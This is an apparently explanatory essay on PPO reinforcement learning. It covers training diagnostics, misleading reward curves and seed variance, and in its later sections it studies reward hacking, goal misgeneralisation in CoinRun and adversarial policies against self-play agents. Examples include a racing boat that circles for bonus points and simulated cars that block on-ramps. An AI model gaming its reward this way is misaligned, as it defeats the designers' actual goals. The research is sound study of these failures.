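Ilyas and colleagues tested how well PPO's internal quantities match what they are meant to represent, starting with the gradient. A standard robot run estimates the gradient from about 2,000 recorded steps. They computed many such estimates for the same policy and compared them with a near-exact gradient from ten million steps. The agreement was poor, got worse as training went on, and was worst on the humanoid, the hardest task. In some cases the correlation was zero or negative. The policies still improved, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

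The critic's large errors on Walker2d were also hidden during training, because its predictions closely matched its targets, including targets outside its training data. Those targets build on the critic's own earlier predictions, so the two can match closely while both are wrong.

In the most direct test, Ilyas and colleagues took policies from several stages of training, moved their parameters along the direction of the next update, and measured the surrogate and the return at each point. They used a million recorded steps per point to measure the return. The surrogate and the return rose together early in training, but later, moving in the direction that raised the surrogate often lowered the return.

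Noise in small batches explains part of the mismatch between the surrogate and the return. When the researchers used far more data per update, TRPO's surrogate matched the return much better. PPO's surrogate did not, and late in training its updates still consistently pointed towards lower returns. This suggests that the step PPO takes is a problem as well as the amount of data, but the experiment does not separate possible causes such as overshooting the clipping range or visiting new situations.

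### How much of the gain comes from the clip

If the surrogate is an unreliable guide, PPO's good results need another explanation. Engstrom and colleagues looked for one in OpenAI's implementation and listed nine details that the original paper barely mentioned or left out. These include scaling the rewards, normalising the robot's sensor readings, using a special scheme to set the initial network weights, and lowering the learning rate over time. They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without such details, averaging each result over at least 80 policies.

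| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with details but no clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO clearly outperforms plain TRPO on all three tasks, which is the comparison earlier work had made. When TRPO uses the same implementation details as PPO, most of that lead disappears on Walker2d and Hopper, and TRPO performs much better than PPO on Humanoid. The choice of algorithm still matters on Humanoid, but it favours TRPO, contrary to PPO's reputation.

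Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO without the clip did about as well as full PPO on Humanoid and only somewhat worse on the other two tasks. This seems to contradict the 2017 comparison, in which PPO without the clip scored below a random policy. Tuning probably explains the difference. The 2017 experiment kept the other settings fixed, whereas Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each version. They chose learning rates roughly four to eight times lower for the version without the clip, and lower learning rates also keep updates small.

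The details changed how far the policy moved at each update, as well as the final score. On the humanoid task, the KL divergence between successive policies kept growing in PPO without the details, but with them it peaked halfway through training and then fell. Engstrom and colleagues point out that whether an algorithm enforces a trust region is "not directly observable from the final rewards". Someone who sees only a good reward curve cannot tell whether the updates were small or, if they were, whether the clip or a low learning rate was the cause.

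### Policies that collapse

Sometimes the policy breaks down altogether. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. They mainly measured the *feature rank* of the policy network's last hidden layer, whose outputs the network uses to choose an action. Feature rank is the number of independent dimensions needed to capture 99 per cent of the variation in those outputs. When the rank is low, the layer represents many different situations in nearly the same way.

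The inputs to this layer's neurons grew steadily larger in every task. The rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups (four tasks, each with two types of neuron). More passes over each batch sped up both changes. In three games and three robot tasks, the policy's performance also collapsed.

On the game Phoenix, nearly all the neurons in the collapsed policy's last hidden layer had become inactive, so the policy gave the same action probabilities whatever was on the screen. Engineers often watch entropy for warning signs, but it stayed high because the fixed probabilities were spread over many actions. The critic's rank was also still high at that point.

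As the rank falls, the network's representations of different situations line up, and so do their gradients, as with x and y in the earlier example. Moalla and colleagues found that the ratios went furthest out of range around the collapse, so clipping failed when it was most needed. In healthy networks, they saw no clear link between the ratios and the quality of the representation. After the collapse, the networks had largely lost the ability to learn new outputs, so they did not recover with further training.

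To test whether the representation helped cause the collapses, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty for changing the inputs to these neurons too much within one update. The penalty kept the rank higher and brought the ratios closer to the limits, and the collapses on Phoenix and a second game, NameThisGame, disappeared. This is good evidence that the representation contributed to the collapses in those games. But the networks were small and lacked the normalisation layers common in larger models, so it is unclear how far the result applies to language models.

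A collapse shows up on the reward curve only once the policy is failing and may be beyond repair. The neurons' inputs start growing much earlier.

### Plateaus from steps that are too large

A policy can keep changing a great deal after its reward curve flattens. Beukman and colleagues found this when they trained PPO to control 512 differently shaped simulated robots and varied how strongly each update kept the policy near earlier versions. When this constraint was weak, the success rate levelled off early, but the gradients and the KL divergence between policies remained large as the policy jumped around a good solution without settling on it.

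Each full PPO iteration can be treated as one step of a noisy optimiser. The step size is how far the policy moves, and the noise comes from estimating the objective on a finite batch. Early on, large steps help because there is plenty of room to improve. Near a good solution, the remaining improvement is small compared with the noise, so the sampled objective becomes a poor guide to the true one.

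The researchers tested this by restarting runs that had levelled off, with a tighter constraint on the policy. Learning resumed at once, and performance reached the level of runs that had used the tighter constraint from the beginning. Loosening the constraint in a good run lowered the success rate to the lower plateau. The network and the task were the same, so neither could have caused the plateau. Tuning the learning rate did not fix the problem.

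Collecting more data per iteration also helps, because it reduces noise and makes the policy change less per step of experience. On Kinetix, a large family of simulated physics puzzles, performance levelled off and then got worse with the standard set-up of about 2,000 parallel copies of the environment. With more than a million copies, it kept improving up to one trillion steps. Beukman and colleagues analyse tasks with frequent rewards and leave those with rare rewards or difficult exploration to future work.

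### What the convergence proofs assume

In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ignore the link to TRPO and treat PPO as policy gradient ascent with extra, less accurate steps on each batch. They prove that the error in the surrogate's gradient is at most a constant times the distance between the current parameters and those used to collect the data. The first step on a batch therefore has no such error, but later steps can have more as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data.

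For exact gradients, this leads to a bound with two parts. The first measures how much optimisation remains, and shrinks with more steps per batch. The second comes from the accumulated error and grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reusing data can therefore speed up learning if the steps are small, but harm it if they are large. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a smoothly changing policy and a well-behaved critic. It also uses a simpler clip that ignores the sign of the advantage.

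Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, include the usual clip and a critic that learns alongside the policy. Their main result requires much more:

- The expected return is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters.
- Gradient noise and advantage estimates are bounded, and the program does not rescale the advantages.
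- The critic can represent the true expected returns exactly, and its training problem is well-behaved near the solution.
- Every relevant action keeps at least some minimum probability.
- The average KL divergence from the data-collecting policy stays within a fixed budget at every gradient step.

Under these conditions, the average squared gradient of the return becomes small, though batch size, policy drift and clipping limit how small it can get. A small gradient means that tiny changes to the policy would barely affect the return, which can be true of an excellent policy or a mediocre one with no easy way to improve.

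The assumptions also differ from practice. The analysis assumes a KL budget, which clipping alone cannot enforce. It also requires a critic capable of exact predictions, but the critics Ilyas and colleagues tested were far from exact. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted PPO with neural networks.

### Reading the policy loss and the critic loss

Training software usually plots the *policy loss*, which is the clipped objective with its sign reversed. Unlike most losses in machine learning, it does not show whether the model is improving, because it starts again with every batch. At the first gradient step on each batch, all ratios are 1, so the objective is the average advantage, which normalisation sets to zero. The loss therefore starts at zero whether the policy has just begun to learn or has mastered the task.

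With rescaled advantages and ε = 0.2, the clipped objective's average over a minibatch cannot exceed 0.2, whatever the task or the return. A value near zero at the end of an update could mean that the learning rate is very low, or that the policy is failing, since Moalla and colleagues saw the gain per batch shrink towards zero around a collapse.

The *critic loss* is the squared difference between the critic's predictions and its targets, both of which change as the policy changes. If the predictions are always 10 per cent off and the typical return rises from 100 to 1,000, the loss rises from 100 to 10,000, unless the program rescales the rewards. The critic loss can therefore rise sharply while the policy improves. It can also fall because the policy's returns have become easier to predict. A humanoid that falls over in the same way every time has very predictable returns, so its critic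 may have almost no loss.

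## How a reward curve is made and what it leaves out

The average return is a better guide than either loss. But even if the training reward is designed so that a higher return always means better behaviour, the plotted number can mislead, because the training software alters rewards, selects episodes and averages them before plotting the result. The curve also shows performance only under training conditions.

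### How software alters the rewards

Atari training programs commonly *clip* rewards, replacing each one with +1, 0 or −1 according to its sign. Suppose one policy collects thirty 1-point items per game and another collects ten 100-point items. Their real scores are 30 and 1,000, but their clipped returns are 30 and 10, so a plot of clipped returns would put them in the wrong order.

*Normalisation* divides each reward by a running estimate of how widely returns vary. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends keeping rewards between −1 and 1, because large rewards give the critic huge targets. But if returns grow from around 100 to around 1,000 and their spread grows in proportion, the normalised return hardly changes, so its curve looks flat despite the tenfold improvement.

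*Shaping terms* are extra rewards for useful intermediate steps. In PyTorch's football example, a reward for kicking the ball makes the policy more likely to discover scoring. If a goal earned 1 point and a kick earned 0.1, a player that kicked the ball 30 times without scoring would earn 3 points, while one that scored twice with five kicks would earn 2.5. Plotting goals and kicks separately would show which player is better. PyTorch also suggests shrinking the intermediate reward to zero during training. Once it reached zero, the second player's return would have dropped from 2.5 to 2, even if it played the same way.

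Programs can avoid these distortions by recording the original rewards. The Stable-Baselines3 library's documentation page *Evaluation Helper* recommends wrapping the simulator in a recorder called Monitor before making any other changes to it. Otherwise, the evaluation function uses the altered rewards and episode lengths. A comment in *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation* explains that Atari software can signal the end of an episode when the player loses a life, although the game continues. A game with five lives could then appear as five episodes, each with about a fifth of the score.

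### Which episodes the average includes

The 2017 robot experiments averaged results over the last 100 episodes. PPO changed the policy every 2,048 steps, so this average can mix results from many policies. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, 100 episodes take 100,000 steps and the average covers about 49 policies. If the robot falls after 20 steps, 100 episodes take only 2,000 steps and can all come from one policy. The curve can therefore respond slowly when a robot that already stays upright learns to walk faster, but almost immediately when it starts falling over.

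Parallel simulation can skew the average further, because short episodes finish first. Suppose 20 copies of the humanoid start together. In half of all episodes the humanoid falls after 100 steps, for a return of 500. In the other half it stands for the full 1,000 steps, for a return of 5,000. The true average is 2,750. After 100 steps, about ten episodes have finished, all of them falls. An evaluation that stops at the first ten results would give an average of 500.

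*Evaluation*, a guide to testing policies trained with changing tasks, warns that this mistake is easy to make. Stable-Baselines3 avoids it by setting each copy's quota of episodes in advance. For ten episodes on 20 copies, it chooses ten copies and waits for one episode from each, however long that takes.

Training logs have a similar problem just after a restart. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with PPO on 2,048 parallel copies, each of which ran for 24 steps per iteration. A full episode took about 42 iterations, so if all the copies had started new episodes at the same time, every episode that finished before then would have ended early. Bora instead began the later training stages with randomised episode lengths and left the first 30 iterations of each stage off the plots.

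### Exploration noise and changing tasks

Evaluation programs often remove the randomness from the policy's actions, as Stable-Baselines3 does by default, so their results can differ noticeably from the training curve. If that randomness makes an otherwise steady robot fall, the training curve understates what the policy can do.

Bora found the opposite when training the humanoid to lift one foot. The logged foot height during training was 61 to 69 per cent of the target, but without the noise the robot did not lift its foot at all. The noise randomly varied the ankle commands by about 40 degrees, which tipped the foot onto its toe and raised its centre of mass. The foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. More training episodes would only have given a more precise measurement of the noise's effect. Bora solved this by testing the policy without noise and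 counting the height only when the foot carried less than 1 newton.

A *curriculum* changes the tasks during training, usually from easy to hard. The return can fall because the tasks got harder, or rise because they got easier. In the second of Bora's four training stages, the curriculum raised the commanded walking speed to 1.7 metres per second. The next stage loaded the saved network, but the saved file did not include the speed level, so the commanded speed went back to 1.0 metres per second and stayed there for 2,000 iterations. The terrain also became easier. The score for following speed commands rose from 0.717 at the end of the second stage to 0.758 at the end of the third, but the easier conditions may explain the rise.

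For policies trained with a curriculum, *Evaluation* recommends regular tests on tasks drawn evenly from the full range, ideally from a set kept out of training.

### Learning speed and final score

Comparisons between algorithms usually reduce each curve to one number, and the choice of number can change which algorithm wins. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two earlier algorithms, A2C and ACER, on 49 Atari games. They ran each algorithm three times per game, for 40 million frames, and used two ways of counting wins on the same runs.

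| Measure | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging reward over all of training favours algorithms that learn quickly. Suppose one algorithm climbs steadily from 0 to 80 points in the first tenth of training and stays there, while another climbs steadily from 0 to 120 over the whole run. The first averages 76 points and the second 60, but the second ends with the better policy. The Atari results suggest that PPO often learned faster while ACER more often finished higher. The final score matters more to someone who wants to use the trained policy.

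Counting wins also ignores the margins. ACER finished with 37,802 points to PPO's 2,933 on Gopher, and PPO finished with 9,929 to ACER's 50 on Kangaroo, but each game counts as one win.

### Averages over a few seeds

A *seed* determines the random numbers used in a training run, including those used to initialise the network's weights and sample actions. Runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different rewards. Three runs that finish at 3,000, 3,000 and 0 average 2,000, and so do three runs that all finish at 2,000. In the first case, the average curve suggests a mediocre policy that none of the runs produced. Plotting the runs separately would show that one had failed.

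A small set of seeds can also miss failures entirely. If a fifth of runs fail, three runs will all succeed about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), and ten runs about 11 per cent of the time.

Comparisons between algorithms need even more seeds. Suppose final returns have a standard deviation of 1,000 between seeds. An average of three runs has a standard error of 577, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 816, so a lead of 800 points could easily be luck. With ten runs for each algorithm, the standard error of the difference falls to 447. Bora cites two earlier papers, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Patterson and colleagues, as evidence that conclusions in this field are sensitive to seeds, the choice of summary statistic and experimental design.

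Ten thousand test episodes measure one policy accurately, but they do not show how the next training run will turn out, so longer testing does not replace extra seeds.

### A published model that scored 4

In October 2023, a contributor to CleanRL, a library of reinforcement learning programs, tested a published PPO model for the one-legged robot Hopper. Its average return was only 3.83, with a spread of 5.28 (sdpkjc, 2023, *Poor Evaluation Performance in PPO*), although its training curves looked normal. The PPO versions that Engstrom and colleagues tested on Hopper averaged more than 2,000. CleanRL's *PPO Agent Playing Hopper-v4*, probably the page for the model tested in 2023, lists the same main settings as the 2017 robot experiments.

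Three new seeds gave similarly poor results. When sdpkjc evaluated the policy throughout training, the scores were normal at first but later became much worse, which looked like overfitting.

A maintainer replied the same day that the saved model was incomplete. During training, the program rescales every sensor reading by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. If a joint's speed has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, the network receives a reading of 6 as (6 − 2) / 4 = 1. CleanRL had saved the network without these statistics, so the evaluation started with new ones and the network received inputs scaled differently than in training.

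This explanation is convincing, although the thread contains no corrected test on Hopper. In an earlier CleanRL discussion, madlsj's *Why is there no design evaluation and save model module?*, another user retrained an agent, saved the sensor statistics with it, and after reloading it got returns similar to those at the end of training. The diagnosis also fits the decline that sdpkjc saw, since badly scaled inputs can do little harm to a policy that has learned very little. The training curve was probably accurate, but it reflected the performance of the network and the rescaling together, and CleanRL had published only the network.

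### A curriculum that advanced without the skill

Many curricula have a *gate*, a rule that makes the task harder once some measure of success crosses a threshold. In Bora's foot-lifting task, the humanoid had to follow a hand-written motion. The gate allowed a larger lift whenever the average joint-angle error was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees).

That average covered ten joints and the whole motion. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians. If a miss of that size lasts for 30 per cent of the motion, it adds only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10 = 0.03 radians to the average. The logged error was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the gate made the task harder seven times, nearly as fast as its rules allowed, and never blocked an increase. The robot kept both feet on the ground throughout and did not fall, so an extra rule against falling did not help.

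Bora recommends using the largest error instead of the average, and checking separately that the foot has left the ground. Engineers should also log how often a gate refuses, because a gate that always passes gives no information about the skill.

The robot could not have followed the motion as written, because in the lifted pose its centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Bora made seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, and none produced a real lift. After Bora corrected the motion, playing it back was enough to keep the foot clear of the ground.

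### A test that ranked the pushes wrongly

Bora also tested whether the humanoid could recover from sudden pushes. The program started all the copies of the robot together and pushed them all at once after a fixed time. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88 per cent of them, but a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50 per cent.

The robots were walking in step, so the push reached all of them at the same point in their stride. The results applied only to that point, and adding more copies would have made them more precise without correcting this. Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which was longer than one step cycle. The fall rate now rose with the strength of the push, from 3 to 47 per cent for walking robots and from 10 to 62 per cent for standing ones.

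The program also summarised its results incorrectly. It reported the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, whereas the claim was that the robot could survive such a push in every direction. The reported result therefore left out the 38 per cent of robots that fell when pushed in another direction.

Bora's evidence comes from one simulated robot and one training seed. It shows how these errors can arise but not how common they are.

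### Training levels and new levels

Even a carefully constructed curve covers only the situations that occur in training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using a simple platform game called CoinRun. The character starts on the left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin on the far right, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on one set and test it on another.

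"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" describes PPO policies trained for 256 million steps on between 100 and 16,000 levels of the game CoinRun, with five seeds for each number of levels and 10,000 test episodes for each policy. Policies trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Policies trained on an unlimited supply of levels, about two million over a run, did best. In that case nearly every training level is new to the policy, so the training curve also measures performance on new levels.

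Faster training did not always produce better policies. The researchers made the actions more random, either with a larger entropy bonus or by sometimes overriding the policy's choice. This slowed learning, so they extended training to 512 million steps. Performance on new levels improved more than it did with standard methods for reducing overfitting. An engineer who compared only the early training curves might well have rejected the change.

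Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 such games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. PPO overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all of them, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 training levels. They also trained policies on levels in a fixed order, where each success led to the next level and a failure ended the episode. In most games the policies learned to complete the first several levels, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". Tests with the levels in random order showed that the policies had learned almost nothing of general use.

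Researchers still use this kind of split. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained on 200 easy levels per game for 25 million steps, with ten seeds, and tested on the full range. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also used 200 training levels. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the gap between training and test scores as a percentage of the training score, so a policy that scores 10 in training and 7 on new levels has a gap of 30 per cent. The test score matters as well, because a policy that scores 2 on both has no gap but is clearly worse.

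### Policies that run past the coin

A policy can also keep its skills in new conditions but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this *goal misgeneralisation*. They trained PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested the policies with the coin in random places. The policies still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

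The reward was correct throughout, since only the coin earned points. But during training, a policy that went for the coin and one that just moved right would have earned the same reward, so their curves could have been identical. The large number of levels did not help distinguish them, because the coin was in the same place in every level.

Even a test with moved coins can make a policy look more successful than it is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their policy on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a program that just moved right with random jumps got it in 55.50 per cent, since the coin was often on the way. The researchers were promoting a proprietary solution, but these two figures do not depend on it.

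Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained policy's small lead came from avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues used a closer comparison, a policy that could not see the coin and would hit it only by accident. Their policies missed the coin somewhat less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have influenced them weakly.

PPO's critic failed in a different way from the policy, which had learned to move right. The critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Its predictions were highest near that wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, the policy kept moving right in all 114 cases, although the critic assigned a higher value to the position just before the wall.

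More varied training helped a great deal. When the coin's position was random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the policies were much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for policies to find it anywhere. A little variety was not enough in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the policy stopped relying on location.

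The problem also occurs when no object moves to an unusual place. In another of their games, the policy needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was sensible. When the mazes instead had twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

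### Opponents the policy has not met

In self-play, a policy trains against other learning policies or earlier versions of them, so its return depends on its opponents as well as its own skill. Two equally good players each win about half their games, whether they are beginners or experts. The win rate can therefore stay flat while both improve, and a high win rate shows only that the policy beats the opponents it has met.

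*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) used PPO to train simulated robots through competition. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for opponents that could beat these robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block the runner. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and used PPO to train a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the runner's training.

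The new blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for the original one. It never stood up, and won by lying on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner move badly. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games against the new blocker. Against the original blocker, hiding the position raised the runner's losses from 47 to 78 per cent. The runner therefore lost to the new blocker mainly because of how it reacted to what it observed.

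Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the losses. The attack was less reliable in a sumo game, where falling over meant losing. The new opponents knelt in the centre of the ring and did very well against one of three robots, but they did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two. These results use the best of five training runs for each attack, which is reasonable when looking for a weakness but overstates how well a typical run would do.

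Much stronger policies can have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes successful attacks on KataGo, a Go program trained through self-play but not with PPO. The attacks worked even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move.

Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against the blocker that had beaten it. This protected the runner from that blocker, but repeating the attack produced a new one that could beat it. The new blocker won by physically getting in the runner's way, so repeating this training might gradually remove the runner's stranger weaknesses.

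## When a hand-written reward differs from the goal

A reward curve can be accurate and cover all the right conditions but still mislead, because the reward may be the wrong target. Programmers often write the reward by hand as a formula or take it from a game's score. PPO then raises that number whether or not they would like the result.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, define reward hacking for a single policy update. Write J_train for the expected return under the training reward and J_goal for the expected return under the reward the designers intended. An update induces reward hacking if

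J_train(new) > J_train(old) and J_goal(new) < J_goal(old).

A hand-written reward can differ from the goal without a software bug or a strange-looking strategy. Updates that lower the return under both the reward and the goal, such as the policy collapses on Atari games, are not examples of this mismatch because they are failures of optimisation.

### A boat that stops racing

Suppose that in each rollout, a boat in a racing game either wanders about (training reward 1, intended value 0), finishes the race (10 and 10), or circles for bonus targets (14 and 0). The table shows the policy at three points in training.

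| | Wander | Finish | Circle | Average training reward | Average intended value | Advantage of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 4 | +4.1 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 6 | −0.3 |
| Late | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 13.6 | 1 | −3.6 |

Between the early and middle points, the boat wanders less and both averages rise, so anyone who checked the behaviour then would have good reason to trust the reward. Reward hacking appears between the middle and late points, when the training reward rises by another 3.3 while the intended value falls by 5.

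If we treat each rollout as one action, its advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. Finishing the race always earns 10, so its advantage is positive while the average is below 10 and negative once the average passes 10. A correctly working PPO therefore makes finishing more likely at first and less likely later, while the advantage of circling stays positive throughout.

The advantages in this example are exact, so a better critic or a larger batch would not change the direction of the update. Clipping would only slow the update. The reward curve would climb and then flatten just below 14, as it would in a successful run.

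*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts a case that OpenAI reported in 2016, the year before it published PPO. A boat trained to play the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. PPO's clipping played no part in that failure, and the reward would favour the same behaviour under any algorithm that is good at raising the average score.

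### When two rewards can never conflict

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a designer could pick a training reward that rules out such conflicts. They call two rewards *hackable* if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their main theorem shows that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards can avoid conflict only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives all policies the same value, which makes it useless for training.

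A training reward can rank individual behaviours correctly and still give a worse policy a higher return. Suppose the boat can wander, finish slowly or finish fast. The designers value these at 0, 8 and 10, while the training reward gives them 0, 5 and 10. A policy that always finishes slowly averages 5 in training and 8 on the designers' scale. A policy that finishes fast 60 per cent of the time and wanders otherwise averages 6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the training return but lowers the intended one.

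The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only those that almost always choose the same action. It fails for a finite list of policies, where useful rewards that never conflict always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe because that reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. PPO adjusts action probabilities continuously, so its policies do not form a short list.

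A disagreement between the reward and the goal about which of two policies is better matters only if training moves from the better policy to the worse one. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward takes no account of climate change, so in principle some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. This makes the reward hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but it poses little danger. They accept that the definition is arguably too strict, and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Experiments are needed to find out how often hacking happens.

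### Abrupt shifts in more capable policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote flawed proxy rewards for several environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also varied how capable the policies were by changing the network size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable policies often collected more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones.

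In some cases, once the policy passed a certain level of capability, it abruptly switched to a different kind of behaviour and its true reward dropped sharply. For example, a boat that steers badly might earn only 8 points from circling, so its best option is to finish the race for 10. As its steering improves, circling earns 9, then 10, then 11 points. At 11, circling becomes the best option, so the best achievable training reward rises by one point while the intended value of the best policy drops from 10 to 0.

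Good behaviour from a small network or a short run is weak evidence that the same reward will work with a larger network or a longer run. If the policy switches to unwanted behaviour that earns more reward, the reward curve may not show the change, because the new behaviour scores only slightly better at first.

### A biased reward on Hopper

Reward errors can also be very simple. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, trained PPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for a million steps with the correct reward. They then subtracted 1 point from the reward at every step and continued for another 250,000 to one million steps. They tested the policies with the correct reward throughout. The average return over five seeds fell by 30 to 42 per cent, from 3,193 to between 1,862 and 2,250, depending on how long the biased training lasted.

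Subtracting a constant from the reward at each step can change which policy scores higher only if rollouts differ in length. Hopper rollouts do, because they end when the robot falls. Suppose a steady policy earns 3 points a step for 1,000 steps, and a faster one earns 4.5 points a step but falls after 600. Their returns are 3,000 and 2,700. After a deduction of 1 point a step, they are 2,000 and 2,100, so the reward now favours the policy that falls. This is a plausible explanation for the decline, though the study did not test it. The study also measured the decline against the same policies at the end of the correct stage, so some of it could come from the additional training itself.

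In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the reward unchanged and reversed the sign of a random share of the advantages. Reversing 30 per cent had no consistent effect, but reversing 70 per cent cut Hopper's return by 89 to 98 per cent. The larger loss is unsurprising, because the average signal is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 times the correct one, so PPO trains the policy to do badly.

In both experiments, the policy updates continued at a normal-looking size, with no numerical breakdown. The study did not report whether the training return rose, so it does not demonstrate reward hacking in the sense defined above. It does show that performance can fall sharply while the updates look healthy.

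### Proxies that work until PPO optimises them

Designers usually choose a proxy reward because it works for the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this to define reward hacking relative to a *base policy* that represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking has occurred if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

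In the boat example, the two rewards for whole rollouts have a correlation of 0.67 when the early policy is the base policy, so the training reward looks like a decent proxy. The correlation drops to −0.10 under the middle policy. Under the late policy it is −1, because the only behaviours left are finishing and circling, and the two rewards rank these in opposite orders. The correlation changed because the policy changed, while the reward formula stayed the same.

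This definition can give a different result from the one for single updates. Suppose that after the middle point the boat finishes half the time and circles half the time, giving a training reward of 12 and an intended value of 5. The intended value has fallen from 6, so at least one update since then induced reward hacking. But it is still above the base policy's 4, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not count the result as reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise describes the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

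Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on four tasks with hand-written rewards, three of them from the work by Pan and colleagues:

- **Traffic.** The policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. With average speed as the proxy for short commutes, the trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.
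- **Pandemic.** The policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulated outbreak. The proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions.
- **Glucose.** The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The goal is the patient's health, but the proxy puts more weight on saving money on insulin.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters tomatoes in a small grid world. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

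The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in all four tasks. Optimising the proxy without restriction pushed the true reward well below the base policy's in every case. The same happened in a fifth test, which used a reward learned from human preferences.

### Reward errors that do no harm

A wrong reward does not always produce a worse policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which behaviours gain probability under a policy gradient. In the paper's simplest case, the update to a behaviour is its probability multiplied by its advantage. An error therefore usually does little damage if the wrong reward is still below the policy's starting average, because the behaviour generally loses probability anyway. The same is true if the behaviour is very rare at the start, because its reward then hardly affects the update.

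Some errors in the reward even help. Suppose a boat crashes 58 per cent of the time, finishes mid-field 40 per cent of the time and wins 2 per cent of the time, and that the true values of these results are 0, 6 and 10. The average is 2.6, so the push towards finishing mid-field is 0.40 × (6 − 2.6) = 1.36, while the push towards winning is only 0.02 × (10 − 2.6) = 0.15. The policy will therefore drift towards mid-field finishes because it already produces them often.

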